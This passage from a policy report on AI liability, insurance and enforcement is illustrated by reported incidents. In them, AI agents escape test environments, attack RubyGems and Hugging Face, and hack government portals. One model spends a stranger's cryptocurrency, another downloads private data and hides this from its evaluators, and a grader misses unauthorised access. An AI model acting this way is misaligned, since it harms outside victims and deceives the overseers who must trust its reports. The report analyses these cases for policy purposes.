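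By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and neighbouring Illinois were insolvent. The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* explains that Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its fund and left owners to buy private insurance. Private insurers charged more for tanks that were likely to leak, which gave owners a reason to replace them.

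Yin, Kunreuther and White's *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* used 14 years of data on individual sites and found that the switch to private insurance reduced leaks by more than 20%. That meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in one state over eight years, which saved more than $400 million in clean-up costs and environmental damage. The R Street Institute's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation* reports a larger effect from related research, which found about 65% of the leaks expected without the switch.

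Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that insurance can work where safety rules and penalties after a tank leaks do not. Small firms can escape the penalties by going bankrupt and may ignore the rules if inspectors seldom come. An uninsured owner is much easier to catch than one with a poorly maintained tank.

This is good evidence that compulsory insurance can improve safety, but insurers had a much easier job with tanks than they would with AI agents. They could ask about a tank's age and construction, and could tell from thousands of past leaks which tanks were dangerous. The evidence also compares private insurance with a badly designed state fund, so it does not show that private insurers would do better than a public scheme that charged according to risk.

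### The Price-Anderson Act

The usual model for insuring a catastrophe is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers American nuclear power. The owner of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to help the remaining victims.

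After a serious release of radiation, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. Victims can claim against the operator's insurance even if a supplier caused the accident. Operators also share the cost of an accident, which gives each a reason to care about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators created a body to inspect one another's plants.

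Critics call the cap on liability a subsidy because it protects reactor owners from the largest claims for free. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1990), Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated its value at more than $20 million a year for each reactor. The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) put it at about $600,000. The gap shows how hard it is to price a rare disaster, even when engineers understand the technology well.

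The cap can also encourage owners to take less care, since they do not pay for damage above it. Kierans and colleagues note that capping liability does not limit the harm itself, but they think a similar cap could persuade AI developers to accept strict documentation and certification in exchange.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends requiring frontier AI developers to carry insurance. Only the developer would be liable for a catastrophe or a near miss, and its liability would be strict but limited. Trout expects insurers to study how accidents happen, monitor developers, advise them on prevention and lobby for stricter regulation, as they have in nuclear power.

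Weil rejects the cap because he wants liability to deter catastrophes, and he argues that a cap makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims. Regulators also know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so safety rules can make up for the incentive that a cap weakens, but nobody can yet write equivalent rules for frontier AI. Trout would partly address this by charging developers a separate fee for the risks above the cap, which would restore the incentive if the fee reflected each developer's controls.

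Sharing the cost would be harder for AI because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose six of them joined a scheme in which each carried $500 million of insurance and they split the rest equally. After a $5 billion disaster, each would contribute $750 million. The developer that caused it would bear $1.25 billion through its insurance and contribution, so the controls would save it $3.75 million a year in expected losses. The other five would save a total of $11.25 million a year. They would have good reason to insist that it buy the controls, but to enforce this they would need to be able to inspect a competitor's systems.

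### What insurers will cover

At a congressional panel on 13 October, experts discussed applying the Price-Anderson model to AI. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel: AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions* that they saw two obstacles to setting a price: the technology changes quickly, and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. An insurer can survive one leaking fuel tank because the others usually stay sound, but if one flaw affected every hospital using a model, all the claims would arrive together.

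Insurers had begun to limit their exposure before the July breach. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time. From January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. These clauses mainly affect deployers, which might assume that an ordinary policy covers a chatbot's mistakes.

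Some insurers, however, do cover AI that underperforms. Munich Re, a large German company, has sold such policies since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in the insurers' first assessment. Such a policy could suit the wholesaler's agent, because an insurer can measure how often the agent misreads an order and check again later. It would help little with a rare disaster that the first assessment gave no sign of.

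Developers' own insurance appears small compared with the harms that worry Trout and Weil. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. In the invented example, if the developer had $300 million of cover, buying the controls would reduce its premium by only about $1.1 million a year.

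A law could require more, but Weil points out that regulators would first have to estimate the most harm each system was likely to do. Insurers would need similar assessments before deciding whom to cover and how much to charge. They could use evidence such as the outside review of OpenAI's monitoring. An insurer that learned of the gaps in the monitoring could charge a higher premium until the company closed them, or refuse to cover the unmonitored agents.

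## Why are these duties hard to enforce?

A developer that breaks a duty pays for the resulting harm only if somebody notices it, traces it to the developer, proves the failing and collects the money. Suppose victims notice half of all incidents, trace half of those to the developer and win 60% of the cases they bring. The developer then pays for 15% of the harm it causes (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6). In the earlier invented example, a developer without controls would expect to pay $3 million a year in damages, so it would not spend $12 million on controls. Regulators have a similar problem, because they cannot fine a company for a breach they never hear about.

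### Tracing an attack to its source

On 11 May 2026, AI agents began flooding the RubyGems software registry with code packages. They opened a new account every two or three minutes, and RubyGems had to close registration for four days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The packages contained instructions that made a related service, RubyDoc, fetch documents that anyone could have downloaded from British government websites without an attack.

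The agents also tried to use a flaw to steal the credentials that other users needed to publish packages. RubyGems did not fix the flaw until July. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but the researchers quoted in TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* could not rule it out.

RubyGems knew by 12 May that it was under attack, but not who was responsible. *Malicious Ruby Gems Fuel GemStuffer Data Theft Campaign*, an advisory from the security company Hive Pro, treated the episode as covert data theft and credited the attackers with "exceptional stealth". But hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field. By itself, that was a weak clue to who was responsible, because anyone could have put it there.

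Researchers at the Nightingale Collective, a nonprofit, linked the RubyGems agents to OpenAI in September. They had just studied a swarm of agents that used a German wiki as a message board, and OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. The two groups had opened 49 of the same files and used the same methods to retrieve web pages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, for what it called "benign tasks".

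Researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the registry about the attack by its agents. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possible explanations. OpenAI may have been unable to find the attack in its own logs, in which case it needs better ways to search them. Or it may have found the attack and kept quiet, in which case the remedy is a legal duty to report.

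The researchers could identify the agents only because OpenAI had already admitted to a similar swarm, which gave them something to compare the packages with. Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI, found failed attempts to hack Canada's national library and archives that looked like the work of OpenAI's agents, but could not confidently link them to the company, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

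Volunteers have done much of the searching. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, gave the wiki data to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and phrases. An online group he belongs to says it has traced probable agent activity to at least 14 websites. Their method depends on agents leaving messages in public, so it would find nothing if an agent had quietly copied a hospital's private database.

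The developer is in the best position to find such cases, but the work is slow. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations and is searching about 50 petabytes of data, which it expects to take months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). By mid-October the company's public list had 19 incidents. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had identified or published them months later, according to *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, an article on the Romanian news site Financiarul that cites Fortune. In one incident, a model downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data from an organisation's internal system and did not report this to its evaluators.

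The fear of lawsuits that Ramakrishnan described may already be discouraging developers from looking for problems. Four unnamed sources told Reuters that some people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted widening its investigation. In a reply quoted by Willison, OpenAI said claims that its legal team discouraged investigation of the incident "are false". Google did not disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies until The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

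A badly written duty to report incidents could discourage developers from looking for them. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, so a company that never checked its logs would never have to report. Lawmakers would therefore also need to require regular checks, which can take a lot of computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new safety monitoring at 20% during development.

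Another remedy is to make agents identify themselves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses "identity binding", which links an agent or its actions to a legally responsible person or company. If the agents' accounts had carried such a label, RubyGems could have contacted OpenAI on the first day. But websites would have to check the labels, and people who use agents would lose some privacy. Agents that escape their restrictions may also avoid being labelled. In July, agents that had escaped attacked Hugging Face from a test environment on another company's infrastructure, so a label that OpenAI added to traffic leaving its own network might not have reached the victim.

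### Getting the evidence

Even after a victim identifies the developer, most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. OpenAI reconstructed the July breach from its own records. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, and worked with METR and Redwood Research on a separate assessment. These are serious reviewers, but OpenAI engaged them, so Hugging Face would need its own experts in a lawsuit.

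Those experts would want to rerun the model to see whether a cheap safeguard would have stopped it. OpenAI has "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model, according to Quartz (2026). This precaution is sensible, but outsiders can now rerun the model only if OpenAI agrees or a court orders it to cooperate.

An American claimant can normally demand an opponent's documents only after filing a lawsuit. The developer will then ask the judge to protect its trade secrets, often by letting only the other side's lawyers and approved experts see them. This can prevent a rival from learning how a model works, but the victim's own engineers, who know most about the damage, may not see the most important records. Arguments over what to black out can take months, and a small company may settle because it cannot afford them. The EU's new disclosure rules would help an injured person but not a company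 whose server was breached.

The records may also be misleading. AI models often write out their reasoning as they work, and OpenAI uses these notes to monitor its agents. But research has found that the notes do not always reflect a model's real motives (Fortune, 2026). In June, one OpenAI model spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet after writing that somebody would probably steal the funds anyway and that the owner seemed to have abandoned them. If a claimant quoted this note as proof that the model knew it lacked permission, the developer could answer that such notes prove nothing about why the model acted.

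Test results can be wrong even when no one hides anything. In another June incident, an OpenAI model got around a government website's controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. A second model graded its work. Financiarul reports that the grader marked some answers right and others wrong, but did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. Anyone who read only the grades might have thought the test had gone normally.

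The usual remedy, found in the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, is to make developers keep records for at least six years and let courts assume that any missing records would have counted against the developer. A large developer could afford the storage. At an assumed cloud price of two cents per gigabyte a month, 50 petabytes would cost about $1 million a month, or $72 million over six years. Privacy may be a bigger problem than the expense, because the logs would contain customers' documents and conversations and could be stolen at any time while they were kept.

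### Accidents with several causes

Even when a developer can no longer dispute what happened, it can argue that someone else should pay. Before the July agents reached Hugging Face, they exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program for storing software packages. They also used a test environment hosted by Modal, a cloud company. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios that Modal's platform "was not compromised in any way", and that a customer had left an opening through which anyone on the internet could run code (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). OpenAI could therefore blame Artifactory's maker, Modal's customer and the weakness in Hugging Face's own systems.

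Outside testers are another possible defendant. OpenAI says that its testing partner Irregular told some OpenAI models they had no internet access, when a mistake in the test environment had given them access. Irregular also ran the tests in which models from Meta and Google broke into other companies. Irregular built the environments, and the developers supplied the models and chose to rely on Irregular, so a court could reasonably hold both responsible.

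When several firms share the cost of an accident, each has less reason to prevent it. Suppose a faulty agent causes $900,000 of expected harm a year, and its developer, the company that hosts it and the business that uses it each pay a third. The developer could prevent all the harm for $400,000, which would leave society $500,000 better off. But the developer would be spending $400,000 to avoid $300,000 in damages, so it does nothing. If it had to pay the full $900,000, it would fix the agent.

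The other two firms could solve the problem by paying the developer to make the repair. They would save $600,000 between them, so both would gain even if they covered the whole $400,000 cost. This is realistic if three large companies negotiate a contract, but much less so if thousands of small businesses have clicked "accept" on the developer's standard terms.

Developers' standard terms usually leave the customer with most of the risk. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 generally limited its liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's commercial terms and Google Cloud's standard terms have set a similar limit. For consumers, OpenAI's terms of December 2024 set the limit at 12 months' payments or $100, whichever was greater. If a wholesaler paid a developer $60,000 a year on such terms and the developer's AI agent spent $720,000 on unwanted chairs,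 the wholesaler could recover at most $60,000, or about 8% of its loss. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

A limit of this kind does not bind outsiders, so Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI for its full loss. But a developer can pass outsiders' claims on to its customers through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's costs. OpenAI's 2023 terms required business customers to indemnify it against outsiders' claims about the applications they built. If a start-up's medical app harmed a patient and the patient sued OpenAI, the start-up might have to pay OpenAI's damages and legal bills. In return, OpenAI mainly protected these customers against claims that its services infringed intellectual property rights.

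The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would cancel such indemnities for catastrophic harm. It would also let victims collect all their damages from any frontier developer that contributed to the model, without waiting for the companies to settle how much each owes. That developer could then recover a share from the others, based on how much each had contributed to the harm.

The deployers, hosts and users whom the act exempts would have less reason to be careful, although patients could still sue a hospital for negligence if it ignored repeated warnings from its model. Developers would probably also raise their prices for hospitals or refuse to serve them, much as DuPont stopped supplying implant makers. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by letting developers recover money from careless customers, but then the companies would again be arguing about what percentage of the blame each should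 bear.

### Copied models and foreign developers

Making a developer pay is not enough if a dangerous model is still running. A court can order the developer to repair or withdraw a model it hosts. If the developer has published the weights, the court can order it and other hosts, such as Hugging Face, to take them down. Cloud companies could also refuse to run the model. None of this deletes copies that people have already saved, and even a very large model fits on an ordinary hard drive. The developer can publish a repaired version, but a criminal has no reason to install it.

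The ARCH Act would hold developers liable for five years for catastrophes caused by their models, including models that other people derive from them, but it would not recall the copies. Suppose a published model creates a 0.1% chance each year of a $5 billion catastrophe, and people use copies of it for ten years. The total expected harm is about $50 million, and the developer would be liable for about $25 million of it.

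There are good reasons to limit how long a developer is liable. Insurers find it hard to price liability that never ends, and a developer has less influence over a model each year as others alter it. A model may also become less dangerous as defenders fix the weaknesses it could exploit. If most of the expected harm came in the first two or three years, the developer would still be liable for nearly all of that harm. The rule would then give the developer a strong reason to test, before publishing the model, what criminals could do with it.

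But an old model could also become more dangerous if people gave it better tools or trained it further, and a group that wanted to misuse it might need several years to learn how. The developer would owe nothing under the act for a catastrophe in the sixth year, even if it had foreseen the danger. The limit also gives developers little certainty, because victims would have six years from discovering an injury to sue. A developer could face a lawsuit 11 years after release, or later if the injury took time to appear.

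A five-year liability period is a reasonable compromise for compensating victims, but no liability period can stop people from using copies of a model. Releasing the weights in stages, first to approved researchers and then to the public, is more cautious and gives the developer time to find faults while it can still correct them. But this delays useful work by people who aren't approved, and any of the researchers could leak a copy.

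These duties are also hard to enforce against foreign developers. The ARCH Act would apply to a developer anywhere if its model harmed a resident of the state, but a judgment is worth little if the developer has no money or property in the United States. Several important developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese. A court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment in 2017, so collecting in China is possible, but a claimant could not count on it in a politically sensitive case about AI.

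When the developer is abroad, legislators usually try to hold a domestic business liable, such as the importer under the EU's product liability directive or the American deployer under the AI LEAD Act. This gives victims a defendant they can reach, but the cost falls on a business that cannot see how the model was trained. That business may stop using good foreign models because it cannot judge them. If the model is free to download, there may be no importer to hold liable.

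For most of the world, OpenAI is a foreign developer too. One of its agents got into an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed this on 24 September, after a phone call with Sam Altman, and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The owner of a small German wiki could not expect to speak to Altman, and would have to decide whether the wiki is worth the cost of suing in California.

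### Fines compared with revenue

A fine that would ruin a start-up may make little difference to a large developer. In September, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. That is about $192 million a day. The figure is uncertain and measures sales rather than profit, so the comparison below is only an illustration.

| Penalty | Maximum | Time OpenAI would take to earn it |
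|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| ARCH Act, most violations | $5 million | 38 minutes |
| AI Kill Switch Act, breaking the rules | $2 million a day (1% of daily revenue) | 15 minutes for each day |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order | $20 million a day (10%) | 2.5 hours for each day |
| EU AI Act, most duties | 3% of yearly turnover, or $2.1 billion | 11 days |

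Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could lose more money by obeying a shutdown order than by paying even the larger fine for defying it. If the government ordered OpenAI to shut down a system that brought in half its revenue, obeying would cost the company about $96 million a day in sales, while defying the order would cost $20 million. The fine alone would not be enough to make OpenAI obey, but the company would have other reasons to, including its reputation and the likelihood that a judge would order it to comply. Executives who disobey a judge can go to jail.

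Smaller fines also deter little when inspectors seldom catch anyone. In the invented example, the developer saves $12 million a year by leaving out the controls. If it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $120 million to deter it. A fine of $1 million would be too small even if the regulator always caught the developer. A fine of $2 million a day would reach $120 million after 60 days, provided it ran from the day the developer broke the rule, not the day an inspector noticed.

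The EU links the maximum fine to turnover, which keeps it in proportion as a developer grows. But very large fines give companies a reason to fight them in court for years. The European Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market position, and an EU court annulled the fine in 2022. A regulator that expects 13 years of litigation may prefer a small settlement. Smaller fines imposed quickly and often might deter developers more, but they require inspectors who find the breaches.

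### Certificates and inspectors

A developer can pass an inspection even if its product is unsafe. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system, and PIP hid the evidence before the certifier's announced visits. Hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants by the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's highest court held that certifiers had no general duty under the law at the time to make surprise visits or test devices. They had to investigate only if they had evidence that something was wrong.

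A certifier that read the test reports for the emergency triage model but never ran the model could miss a fault, as TÜV Rheinland missed the silicone. Many AI agents also have little documentation for a certifier to read. A review of 30 agents by MIT's computer science laboratory found that half had published safety frameworks and one in three had no such documentation (Gizmodo). The Illinois audits would at least require the largest developers to produce some documentation.

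After the PIP scandal, the EU required certifiers to make surprise visits and tightened the rules for medical devices generally. This made certificates more meaningful but harder to get. Certifiers could not keep up, and in 2023 the EU extended its deadlines to as late as 2028 because it feared hospitals would run short of devices. Strict checks on AI models could cause a similar backlog, especially in the first years, when few people will know how to do them.

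Regulators that rely on a company's own staff can also lack the people and knowledge to check their work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), found that the responsible FAA office had about 45 people to oversee some 1,500 at Boeing. It also found that the FAA did not adequately understand the flight control system involved in the crashes, partly because Boeing's documentation of it was fragmented.

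Even a specialised public body can lose control of a test. The UK's AI Security Institute, which employs researchers to examine frontier models, ran a cybersecurity evaluation in late July. In its account, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts. As far as the institute knows, they failed to break into anything. According to OpenAI, the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. Its quick response and prompt publication compare well with the developers' record, but the agents had been at work since 25 July, so its experts took up to three days to notice.

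Governments could hire more experts. An agency with 200 engineers who each cost $400,000 a year would need $80 million, eight times the most that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could receive in the 2026 fiscal year. At the reported rate, OpenAI earns that in ten hours, so a fee on the largest developers could easily pay for it. Recruiting the engineers would be harder. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them, and an inspector who hopes to return to one of them may hesitate to fail its product. A two-year ban on taking such jobs would reduce the conflict of interest but make the agency's jobs harder to fill.
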